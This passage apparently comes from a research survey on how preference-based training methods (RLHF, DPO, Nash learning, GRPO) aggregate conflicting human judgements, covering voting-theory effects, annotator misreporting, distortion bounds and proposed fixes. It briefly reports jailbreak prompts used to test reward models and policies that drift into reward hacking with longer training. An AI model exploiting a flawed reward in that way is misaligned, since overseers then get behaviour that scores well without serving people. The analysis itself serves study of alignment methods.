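Answer a has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others, so the majority's choice is also the best on average. But the reward model ranks b first, because 90% of people prefer b to c and only 60% prefer a to c. The fitted score for b is about 0.15 higher than for a, which implies that 54% of people would choose b over a, when only 40% do.

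How often c is sampled determines which of the better answers, a or b, comes first. If a and b share the remaining samples equally, a comes first when c makes up less than a quarter of the sampled answers, and b comes first when c makes up more than a quarter. Yet only the 10% who dislike both a and b rank c first, and a sensible policy would seldom produce it.

Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which raising a third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% is enough to reverse the order of the other two. The order is this easy to reverse because people are almost evenly divided between those two answers. They also look for the effect in a survey question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others value each of the four options, then calculated which option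 would rank first by Borda count and which by average utility. The Borda winner was only the second or third preference of every group, while the option with the highest average utility was "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each option appeared as a rival changed the Borda winner.

In the survey, the three groups' opinions vary enough that the rules give different results, and Shirali and colleagues found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. But the respondents were describing their own plans, not judging which answer a model should give to everyone. The estimated utilities also depend on an assumed formula that links utilities to choices.

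Showing annotators more than two answers at once creates a different problem. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to several answers assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two answers does not depend on the other options. Xu and colleagues argue that IIA cannot hold for text, because many answers mean practically the same thing. Suppose half of a population loves dogs and half loves cats, so half choose "dog" when the options are "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" splits the cat lovers between two words, and half the population still chooses "dog". But a formula that scores the three words equally predicts that only a third will choose "dog".

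In their main example, 60% of people prefer concise explanations to verbose ones, and nobody cares which explanation of their preferred kind they get. If an annotator sees one of each, the concise one wins 60% of the time, and the reward model scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If the annotator instead picks the best of three, two concise and one verbose, people who prefer concise explanations split their votes, so each concise explanation gets 30% and the verbose one gets 40%. The reward model then scores the verbose explanation higher by log(0.4/0.3), about 0.29, although most people prefer a concise one.

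The mistake arises because the formula predicts that two equally good kinds of answer will each win in proportion to their share of the candidates. Suppose the model writing the candidates is concise 80% of the time and annotators see four at once. In sets that contain both kinds, about 66% of the candidates are concise, so equally good concise explanations would win 66% of the time. They win only 60%, so the reward model scores them lower than the other kind. A model that already writes mostly what people want therefore produces data that train it to do so less.

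Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert such choices into pairs, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion doesn't help if annotators only pick a favourite. In the example with three explanations, each person who picks a concise one supplies one comparison in which concise beats verbose, while each person who picks the verbose one supplies two in which verbose beats concise. This averages 0.6 comparisons per person in favour of concise and 0.8 in favour of verbose, which again gives the verbose explanation a lead of log(4/3).

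Complete rankings avoid the problem, because people who like concise explanations then rank both concise ones above the verbose one. OpenAI's contractors gave complete rankings for InstructGPT. The annotators for Community Alignment only picked one answer out of four, so a developer who turns those picks into pairs risks this error wherever the four include near-duplicates. Writing the candidates together to represent diverse values makes near-duplicates less common, which is another reason to do it.

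### When annotators gain by misreporting

A voting rule that counts how often an answer beats its rivals gives voters a reason to lie about how they rank the answers. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers a, b, c from best to worst, and 40% rank them b, a, c. If they all choose honestly, a has a Borda count of 0.70 and b has 0.63, so a wins. If the 40% pretend to prefer c to a, even though everyone ranks c last, the count for a falls to 0.57 and their favourite, b, wins. Only half of the minority would need to do this to change the result.

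Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which scholars of voting have long known about. It arises only when there are at least three answers, because with two an annotator can do no better than choose the one she prefers. Annotators also need some idea of what others will choose, and enough of them must act together to affect the totals.

The incentive to lie also depends on how the developer uses the scores. The example assumes the trained model always gives the highest-scoring answer, as it nearly would with a weak KL penalty. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a model that instead chooses between two answers with the fitted probabilities. In their setting, annotators who choose without noise cannot gain by lying, because each vote adds to the average for that query. Annotators who choose noisily gain by exaggerating. For example, someone with a mild preference who would honestly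 pick her favourite 73% of the time does better by picking it every time.

Neither analysis measures how often annotators do any of this. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to care how the finished model behaves, and guidelines and quality checks make persistent lying risky. Users who rate answers in a product they rely on, and organised groups who want a model to take their side, have more to gain from lying.

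### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to find out how much hidden context affects a dataset, which they call distributional preference learning (DPL). The reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version it gives a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the predicted probability that a beats b is

Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

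where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some people love and others hate gets a large s, which pulls its predicted share towards 50% against every rival. A second version spreads each answer's score over ten fixed levels. From either version, developers can calculate the explained variance:

r² = Var(m) / (Var(m) + average of s²)

A value of 1 means the text of the answer fully accounts for the scores. A low value means something outside the text has a large effect on them.

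The researchers first tested the method on artificial data in which hidden context affected only some of the answers. The ordinary reward model's scores followed the Borda count instead of average utility, as the theorem predicts, and DPL gave the affected answers wide distributions. They then used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other. They trained reward models based on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each part and on the mixture. To see whether the conflict had practical effects, they also checked how often ordinary reward models gave the harmful answer the higher score when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one designed to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse.

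| Training data | r² (mean and standard deviation) | r² (ten levels) | Ordinary model prefers the harmful answer | Ordinary model's accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless part | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Mixture | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixture's r² fell well below that of either part, which suggests that DPL detected the conflict between the two goals. If the parts had differed only in how noisy their labels were, the mixture's r² should have fallen between theirs. The r² values themselves are harder to interpret, because the two versions of DPL give quite different values for the same data, and careless labelling lowers r² just as disagreement does.

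The hidden context in this test was the goal annotators were labelling for, not who they were. In the original data, prompts in the harmless part mostly tried to provoke bad behaviour and prompts in the helpful part mostly didn't, so a reward model could infer the goal from the prompt. To prevent this and sharpen the conflict, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite goal. The experiment shows that DPL can detect a large conflict, but it does not measure how much people disagree in ordinary preference data. The first result, with the original labels, also shows that some context is only partly hidden.

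Detecting conflicts between people is likely to be harder. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods, including most ways of fitting a model by minimising a loss, cannot use anonymous comparisons to reliably estimate how much people's utility differences vary. DPL avoids this limit by assuming a shape for the distribution of scores, so its estimates are only as accurate as that assumption. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, reward models that predicted a spread of judgements were only slightly better than guessing at identifying pairs people disagreed on.

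Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the distributions to make the reward model cautious. The cautious model compares answers by the bottom 1% of their score distributions rather than by their averages, so an answer loses if it would score very badly in some contexts. One example is a request for an encyclopaedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. A full article scores higher on average than a refusal, but its distribution is wider and its worst case is lower, so the cautious model prefers the refusal. With the ten-level version of DPL, this method cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness unchanged at 66.2%. With the other version of DPL, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3% and accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points.

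Caution works here because one of the two conflicting goals is avoiding harm, and refusing is reasonable when they conflict. Caution would not help the low-income students. The answer that mentions the grant is worse for 80% of readers, so it has a lower worst-case reward, and a cautious reward model would also favor the answer without the grant.

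## How much average benefit can be lost, and what further data recovers

Pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, which can put an answer first even when another would benefit people more on average. Noisy choices contain some information about how much people care, but anonymous comparisons don't show which choices came from the same person, so they mix that information together in a way that no method can fully undo.

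### Two populations that make the same choices

Suppose that 20% of people prefer answer a to answer b by 5 units of utility, and the other 80% prefer b to a by half a unit. Everyone chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes, so the minority picks a 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time. Overall, a wins

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 50%

of comparisons, and its average advantage is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.6. Now swap the two answers, so that the minority strongly prefers b and the majority slightly prefers a. The split is still 50–50, but now b is better by 0.6. (A minority of 19.9% would make the split exactly even.) With one comparison from each person, a developer sees a series of fair coin tosses in both cases, and collecting a million more would not help.

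Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem arises whenever the probability of a choice varies continuously with utility, not only when it follows the logistic curve. In any population, multiplying everyone's utilities by 100 and adding indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total leaves the average utilities unchanged, but every answer then wins between 49.5% and 50.5% of its comparisons with any other. Larger multipliers, with proportionally more indifferent people, bring these win rates as close to 50% as one likes, whichever answer is best. No method can therefore guarantee to order answers by average utility better than guessing would.

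Few real populations consist of 99% indifferent people and 1% with enormous stakes. The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every population, so developers can either assume something about how preferences vary or collect data beyond anonymous comparisons.

### Measuring the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the loss can get. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same choice sharpness κ. They then define a method's distortion as

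(highest average utility of any permitted policy) / (average utility of the policy the method produces)

in the worst population, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of the average utility they could have had.

If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^−κ) / (1 − e^−κ)

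when there are many possible answers. At κ = 5 this is about 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility.

The earlier example of a minority with strong preferences shows why. Dividing its utilities by 5 and setting κ = 5 leaves everyone's choices unchanged. The minority then values answer a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority values a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. People split evenly on every pair of answers, so the data doesn't distinguish a, even though its average utility is about 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08. With a hundred answers, a guess has a 1% chance of picking a and otherwise gets 0.08, about 2.5 times less than a's average utility. Making the majority's preference even weaker raises this ratio to the full 2.53.

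The formula measures how much the logistic curve bends. It divides the curve's slope at zero, where the majority's weak preferences lie, by its average slope between zero and κ, the range that the minority's strong preferences span. When κ is small, the curve is nearly straight over that range, so little average benefit is lost.

| Choice sharpness κ | Chance of choosing one's best answer over one's worst | Most that any method can guarantee | What RLHF guarantees without a KL penalty |
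|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | at least 85% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | at least 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | at least 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | at least 4% |

The last column follows from Gölz and colleagues' upper bound on RLHF's distortion, which is the square of the bound for the best method. They also prove that RLHF's true guarantee is strictly worse than the best method's, and that RLHF's distortion grows at least about as fast as κ when κ is large. In their model, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

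These percentages depend on what counts as zero utility. If everyone got at least 0.5 utility from every answer, distortion could never exceed 2, however people chose. Limiting everyone's utility to the same range also limits how much more one person can have at stake than another. Distortion concerns only average utility, so a policy with the best possible distortion of 1 could still leave a small group with zero utility. Objectives that protect the worst-off group try to prevent this.

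### What goes wrong when the policy must stay near the reference

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can then grow exponentially with κ. Their construction uses three answers, and with κ = 5 it can look like this:

| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97.5% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 2.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
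| Average utility | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Suppose c is a thousand times as common among the candidate answers as a or b. Then nearly every comparison involving a or b is with c, and both usually lose. But b wins slightly more often (3.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for a) because its few supporters choose it so reliably. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although 71% of people would choose a over b.

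This would do no harm if the policy could give answer c. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces c and divides its answers evenly between a and b. A modest KL limit lets training move all the probability from one of these to the other, but not to c. In this case RLHF moves it to b, the majority loses, and people get an average of 0.025 when they could have had 0.195, nearly eight times as much.

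The example requires candidate answers very unlike those of the reference policy. A developer who reuses comparisons between other models' answers comes closer to this situation than one who samples candidates from the model being trained. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how large RLHF's distortion is when the distribution of candidate answers exactly matches the reference policy.

They also prove that the distortion has no upper limit if developers compare some answers mostly with particular rivals. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Such a ranking could therefore be badly wrong, although the result doesn't establish that Chatbot Arena's is.

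### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2024, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which avoids giving each answer a score. Developers instead train a model to predict, for any two answers, what share of people prefer the first. Training then resembles a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each does well if people tend to prefer its answers to its opponent's. The aim is a policy that no opponent within the KL limit can beat more than half the time.

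Such a policy sometimes has to mix answers. If two thirds of people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, then each answer loses to another, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time loses to none of them. No set of scores could represent these preferences, because scores always put at least one answer at the top. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery.

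Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion exactly matches the lower bound for any method. The trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. At κ = 5, this guarantees that the trained policy's average utility is at least 39% of the highest. The proof doesn't depend on how developers sampled the candidates or where the reference policy started. In the example with three answers, Nash learning would compare a and b directly and choose a.

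Nash learning does little for a minority, however. With only two answers and no KL limit, it always gives the one that the majority prefers. The low-income students from the previous section would still not hear about the Pell Grant, and group B would still get the answer it likes less on every disputed prompt. The method does improve robustness to an unfortunate choice of candidates, and can do so with the comparisons that developers already have.

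### Whether real losses come close to the worst case

Gölz and colleagues suggest one way to choose a realistic κ. To illustrate, they assume that people pick their least preferred answer over their most preferred one 1% of the time, a figure that isn't measured. Then κ is log 99, about 4.6, and the best guarantee is a distortion of 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case.

There seems to be no published estimate of distortion for the comparisons developers use in RLHF. The closest evidence comes from Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik's *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2026). They used film ratings from MovieLens, sampling 100 users and 25 films at a time, and a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. They described each person and each option by a list of features, and assumed that a person's utility from an option depends on how well the two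 lists match. For each set of rankings, they calculated the worst distortion among all the utilities that could have produced it.

Ge and colleagues found that the worst case became milder as they used more features, although in theory more features allow larger losses. They conclude that using rankings in place of utilities matters less in practice when the options are described in more detail. This is mildly reassuring for language models, which represent answers with thousands of features. But their data link all of a person's rankings together, which gives more information than anonymous comparisons. Ge and colleagues also scale everyone's preferences to the same total, which largely excludes cases where a minority has far more at stake than other people. The same caution about such minorities applies to the limited average losses that Wojtowicz and colleagues found.

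### The sign estimator: a new loss for the same data

The simplest repair changes only the loss function. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that, for any two answers, people's utility differences are spread symmetrically around the average difference. For everyone whose preference for the first answer is 2 units stronger than average, someone else's is 2 units weaker. Under this assumption, the majority always chooses the answer with the higher average utility.

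The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can go wrong even then, because it tries to match the size of every majority and may get the direction of some pairs wrong in the process. The sign estimator ignores the sizes. It looks for scores that put the chosen answer first in as many comparisons as possible:

maximise: the share of comparisons in which r(chosen answer) > r(rejected answer)

In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred answer a to both b and c, and 90% preferred b to c. RLHF ranked b first because b beat c so heavily. The sign estimator selects the order a, b, c because it agrees with the majority on all three pairs. This correctly puts a first, since a has the highest average utility.

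The sign estimator cannot help when most people prefer an option that is worse on average. Aouad and colleagues introduce the problem with an example much like the Pell Grant, in which 70% of people gain 1 unit from an option and 30% lose a large amount. These preferences are far from symmetric and more than half of people's choices favour the option, so the sign estimator would choose it, as RLHF does.

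The researchers tested the method on simulated people because they needed to know each person's true utilities. They took 200 personas from a set of "digital twins", each based on one person's answers to about 500 questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to the other. The researchers used these probabilities to fit a utility function for each persona, treated the average of these functions as the truth, and generated choices for the two methods to learn from.

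The sign estimator ordered about 8% of pairs differently from the true average, compared with 12–13% for the standard loss. The angle between the estimated and true directions of average utility fell from 63° to 41° (0° is a perfect match and 90° is no relationship). The researchers did not make the preferences symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption of symmetry. It also did better than an algorithm that sorted the personas into two, three or five groups.

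The personas may differ from one another in ways that real people don't. They also disagreed little, as two personas' probabilities of choosing an answer typically differed by about 10 percentage points. *The Sign Estimator*, a version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, adds tests on real feedback and reports more accurate predictions of people's preferences than the standard method. This is useful evidence, but a method can predict choices well without finding the answer with the highest average utility, which nobody can observe in real data.

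The method also has practical drawbacks. Counting correct comparisons gives a loss that changes in jumps, so developers have to approximate it with a smooth curve that they sharpen during training. In theory, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. The method finds the direction of average utility but not its scale, so developers have to set the KL penalty by trial and error. Still, anyone with an ordinary preference dataset could try it today.

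### Two choices from the same person

The next repair requires data on which comparisons came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use this data to estimate how much the utility difference between two responses varies from person to person. They then add a correction to DPO's loss for this variation, which pooling ignores.

They train a second model on pairs of comparisons by one person, to predict how likely someone is to make both of two given choices. They then apply it to the same comparison twice. If person i chooses the first answer with probability pᵢ, the model estimates two averages:

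J₁ = average of pᵢ²  (choosing the first answer both times)

J₂ = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)  (choosing the first answer, then the second)

These add up to the average of pᵢ, which gives the variances:

Var(pᵢ) = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

Var(Δ) ≈ Var(pᵢ) / σ′(Δ̄)²

Here Δ is a person's utility difference between the answers, Δ̄ is its average, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. Repeating items measures the same Var(pᵢ) directly. The second model makes repetition unnecessary if what it learns from different comparisons carries over to identical ones.

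The correction is only partial when some preferences are strong. In the previous section's example with a 70/30 split, the answer that was better on average won only 48% of comparisons, compared with DPO's predicted 62%. The true variance is 5.25, but the formula estimates it at about 1.9 because the strong preferences lie where the logistic curve is nearly flat. The correction therefore lowers the prediction only to 57%, still well above 48%. This may be why Shirali and colleagues got better experimental results when they used a stronger correction than their theory prescribes.

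Developers could easily collect the data the method needs. They pay annotators, so they can tell which comparisons came from the same person, and would only have to keep an anonymous annotator identifier with each comparison. The PRISM, Community Alignment and MultiPref datasets already include such identifiers.

### Labels from every type of user

With much richer data, developers could in principle find the best policy for the average exactly. Shirali and colleagues imagine a population with n equally common types of user, in which one member of each type labels every comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each person's odds of choosing the first answer are exp(Δ). Multiplying the odds of all n people gives

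P(all choose the first) / P(all choose the second) = exp(sum of the Δs) = exp(n · Δ̄)

The unanimous verdicts therefore reveal the average, and a version of DPO trained only on them finds the right policy.

Suppose four of five types of student each lose 1 unit when an answer mentions the Pell Grant, while the fifth gains 20. Each of the four still chooses that answer 27% of the time. All five choose it in about 0.5% of comparisons and almost never all reject it, so the method correctly learns to mention the grant. If the fifth type gained only 2 units, unanimous rejections would outnumber unanimous approvals by about seven to one, and the method would correctly leave the grant out. Ordinary pooling would leave it out in both cases.

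But in the first case the method discards more than 99% of the labels, including every comparison on which people disagreed. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and always finds the best policy for the average must ignore these comparisons. The same average can occur with many different frequencies of, say, a three-to-two split, so giving such splits any weight would lead to the wrong policy for some population. To use all the data, developers would have to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results.

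The method also assumes that when people choose against their own preference, which they rarely do, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If everyone always chose what they preferred, a disputed comparison would never produce a unanimous verdict. Current data collection also can't supply the labels the method needs. MultiPref has four labels for each comparison and part of Community Alignment has at least ten, but nobody has established how many types of user there are or recruited one of each for every item.

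### Rankings of three answers

A ranking of three answers provides several comparisons from the same person, so there is no need to track people across tasks. Gölz and colleagues note that their lower bound for all methods no longer applies once each person makes two or more comparisons, because a complex enough method might find the best answer from how each person's choices are related. The bound still holds for RLHF, Nash learning and other methods that rarely or never pick an answer that loses to every other answer.

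Rankings can reveal that an answer divides people even when pairwise comparisons don't, as in the population where every pair split evenly. A minority of about 20% valued answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the majority slightly preferred every other answer to a. Suppose each person ranks a and two other answers by picking a favourite of the three, then a favourite of the remaining two. The minority nearly always puts a first and the majority most often puts it last, so a comes second only 23% of the time, compared with 38% for each of the other two.

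A developer can be much more confident that people are divided over an answer than about whether a few people love it or a few people hate it. If the minority strongly disliked a and the majority slightly liked it, a would come in the middle 27% of the time. In both cases it comes first exactly as often as last, because people split evenly on each pair. A few thousand rankings could distinguish 23% from 27%, but the conclusion would depend on people choosing with exactly the kind of noise the formula assumes.

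Annotators can produce such data, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, but splitting the rankings into pairs for the standard loss discards the pattern. Developers who kept the original rankings could still use it.

### Recording how strongly people prefer an answer

The most direct remedy is to measure the strength of each preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on choices together with some sign of strength, such as how quickly the annotator answered. Some people answer faster than others, so the method compares response times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. It sorts each group from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to comparisons nearer the top. Because the method uses only the order, it doesn't need to convert seconds into units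 of utility.

Three signals were tested on MultiPref, and the resulting reward models were evaluated on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry loss. Using annotators' statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each comparison.

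Agreement is the wrong signal for finding a minority with a lot at stake, though. Four out of five students would agree to leave out the Pell Grant, so the method would treat this as a fairly strong preference and might widen the gap in scores. Asking annotators how strong their preferences are is more promising, because a low-income student could say the grant matters a great deal and the others could call it a slight annoyance. Comparing one annotator's answers with each other would show that the grant matters more to her than other things do, but not that it matters more to her than to someone else. Developers would still have to decide how to weigh one person's strongest preference against another's, and people who know that strength counts have a reason to exaggerate.

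Kaufmann and colleagues measured how accurately the reward models predicted preferred answers. They did not measure how much different groups would benefit, or use the method to train a large language model. The graded judgements the method uses are easy to get, however, because many annotation projects already collect them and developers would only have to keep them.

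## How policy training weights prompts and majorities

Even if a reward model predicted annotators' choices perfectly, the policy trained on it could still capture their preferences unevenly. Training changes the policy's behaviour far more on some prompts than on others. When a narrow majority of annotators prefers one answer to a prompt, training can also make the policy give that answer almost every time.

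### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, explain part of the difference between prompts by a quantity they call preference variance. Draw two answers to a prompt at random from the policy and find the probability that the first would be chosen over the second. Preference variance measures how much this probability changes from one pair to the next:

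PVar(x) = Var[P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x)], with y₁ and y₂ drawn independently from π(· | x)

The average probability is always 50%, because each pair is equally likely to come up in either order. The variance is therefore 0 if every pair is a toss-up, and at most 0.25, when one answer in every pair is certain to win. Guo and colleagues give "Are you an AI assistant?" as a prompt with low variance, since the answers are nearly all alike. "How to hack a computer?" has high variance because some answers comply and others refuse.

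Preference variance is highest when everyone agrees which answer in each pair is better, and it is zero when people are evenly divided over every pair, so high variance does not mean that people disagree.

For DPO, Guo and colleagues derive a limit on the gradient, which determines how far one training step on a prompt moves the model's parameters:

size of the gradient for prompt x ≤ C(x) · PVar(x)^(1/3)

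C(x) depends on β, the length of the answers and how sensitive the model's output is to its parameters. The gradient is at most 0.63 · C(x) at the maximum variance of 0.25, and at most 0.1 · C(x) at a variance of 0.001. The proof treats pairs close to 50/50 separately from the rest. The close pairs push the policy almost equally in both directions, so their effects nearly cancel. Each of the other pairs can contribute a lot to the gradient, but there can't be many of them if the variance is low.

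The formula gives only an upper limit on the gradient's size. A prompt with a variance of 0.001 must have a small gradient relative to C(x), but one with a variance of 0.25 could have a gradient anywhere from zero to 0.63 · C(x), because contributions from different pairs can cancel. C(x) also differs between prompts, so a prompt with long answers and low variance may change the model more than one with short answers and high variance.

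The theorem also has a flaw if taken literally, because it calculates the variance from the preferences implied by the policy being trained. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, when these implied preferences are all 50/50, so the limit would be zero and training could never begin. The flaw arises because the proof doesn't account for which answer in each pair the annotators chose. At the start of training, the same reasoning gives a valid limit if the variance is calculated from the preferences that produced the labels. Guo and colleagues estimate the variance in a similar way in their experiments, using a separate reward model.

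### Training on the prompts with the highest variance

Guo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write five answers to each prompt in the UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena Conversations datasets. Preference variance ranged from near 0 to the maximum of 0.25, and a substantial share of prompts had fairly high values.

They then trained models with DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. They tested two base models on two benchmarks in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers. Models trained on the high-variance half matched or beat those trained on the random half in all 12 comparisons, with leads of up to 3.4 percentage points. Models trained on the low-variance half usually did worst.

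In another experiment, they trained one model on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance and another on the full dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length, the model won 24.8% of comparisons before training, 34.3% after training on the 10%, and 32.5% after training on the full dataset. Across the three scores reported, the model trained on fewer prompts finished 0.6 to 1.8 points ahead. Guo and colleagues give typical standard errors of 1 to 2 points, so these gaps could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that a tenth of the prompts did about as well as all of them, which suggests that the other 90% added little.

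These benchmarks measure general quality as judged by one language model, so they can't show who lost out when the other prompts were dropped. Selecting prompts this way saves a developer a lot of annotation but removes prompts where the reward model gives the answers similar scores. The answers to some of those prompts are practically the same, but the answers to others may divide people evenly.

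### Reward variance in RLHF

Training with a separate reward model has a similar weakness. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is how much the reward varies across answers drawn from the policy:

Var[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x)

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders answers, so squeezing its scores closer together lowers their variance without changing its accuracy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, to the power −1/3. If that variance falls to an eighth of its value, the minimum time doubles.

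In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A high-quality reward model stood in for people's true preferences. Another ranked every pair of answers the same way, but its scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.11. A third ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.63. Despite its perfect accuracy, the low-variance model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models with higher variance. Across the reward models, the correlation between variance and the gain in true reward after one pass through the data was 0.83. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and could fall because of reward hacking.

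The experiment compared reward models, not prompts, but the proof builds on an earlier result that applies to each prompt separately. If the reward varies little across the answers a policy is likely to give to a prompt, the gradient for that prompt almost vanishes. Low variance slows training without changing the optimum, so with unlimited training the policy would reach the optimum on every prompt. Razin and colleagues note that developers usually stop after a few passes through the data to avoid reward hacking, and by then the policy may have changed little on prompts with low variance.

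### Prompts on which people split evenly

These results suggest that prompts on which people split evenly move the policy least. This is an inference, because neither Guo and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues sorted prompts by how people divided over the answers. Suppose that the policy gives two kinds of answer equally often, and people care only about the kind. An accurate pooled reward model would then produce these values:

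| Split between the two kinds | Reward gap | Preference variance | Reward variance | Net pull at the start of DPO (unanimity = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.120 | 5.28 | 98% |
| 80 to 20 | 1.39 | 0.045 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 50 to 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column comes from counting comparisons. At the start of DPO, each comparison pushes the model equally hard towards the chosen answer. If 100 comparisons of the same two answers split 60/40, the minority's 40 cancel 40 of the majority's 60, which leaves a net 20 towards the majority's answer.

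When people are evenly divided between two kinds of answer, both get the same reward, so the trained policy gives each kind as often as the reference policy did. If the reference policy gives one kind 90% of the time, the trained policy does too. The half of users who prefer the other kind then get it only 10% of the time, although they supplied half of the comparisons.

The effect may be smaller in practice for two reasons. Answers that divide people over tone or politics can still differ in accuracy or clarity, and the policy can learn from those differences. Reward models also often fail to detect disagreement, as the tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 showed. If a reward model wrongly scores one side's preferred answer much higher, training will change the policy a lot on a prompt where it should hardly change.

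A direct test would need many people's judgements of the same answers, and part of the Community Alignment dataset has these. A developer could sort the prompts in that part by how evenly people split, train a policy on them, and measure how much the policy changes on each prompt.

### How GRPO rescales rewards

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, can cancel the effect of reward variance. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, has the reward model score them, and gives each answer an advantage that determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from it:

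advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If a group contains equal numbers of two kinds of answer whose rewards differ by g, the standard deviation is g/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the size of g. A prompt on which people split 51 to 49 therefore pushes the policy as hard as one on which they split 99 to 1. If all the rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage is undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes for groups in which every answer is correct.

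The division has a different effect when answers earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, as in mathematics. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, the method weights a small improvement on a prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the model's answers that are right. The weight is 2 if half are right and about 10 if 99% are. Similarly, in a group of eight, dividing by the standard deviation triples the advantages if one answer is right but only doubles them if four are. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also calculates that leaving out the division shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of three in a group of eight.

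*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the result as a bias towards prompts that are almost decided and away from contested ones. A "contested" prompt here is one the model gets right about half the time, so the bias isn't evidence of how training treats prompts that divide people.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. With an ordinary reward model, narrow majorities then move the policy less than wide ones again. Keeping the division makes both move the policy equally, but it also magnifies small scoring errors on prompts where the responses get nearly the same reward.

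### From a 60/40 split to near-certainty

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other. An accurate reward model scores the majority's answer higher by

log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41

At the optimum of policy training, this gap gives

odds of the majority's answer = reference odds × exp(log 1.5 / β) = reference odds × 1.5^(1/β)

If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the odds are 1.5 at β = 1, 2.25 at β = 0.5 and about 58 at β = 0.1. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the majority's answer for three reference policies.

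| Reference policy gives the majority's answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
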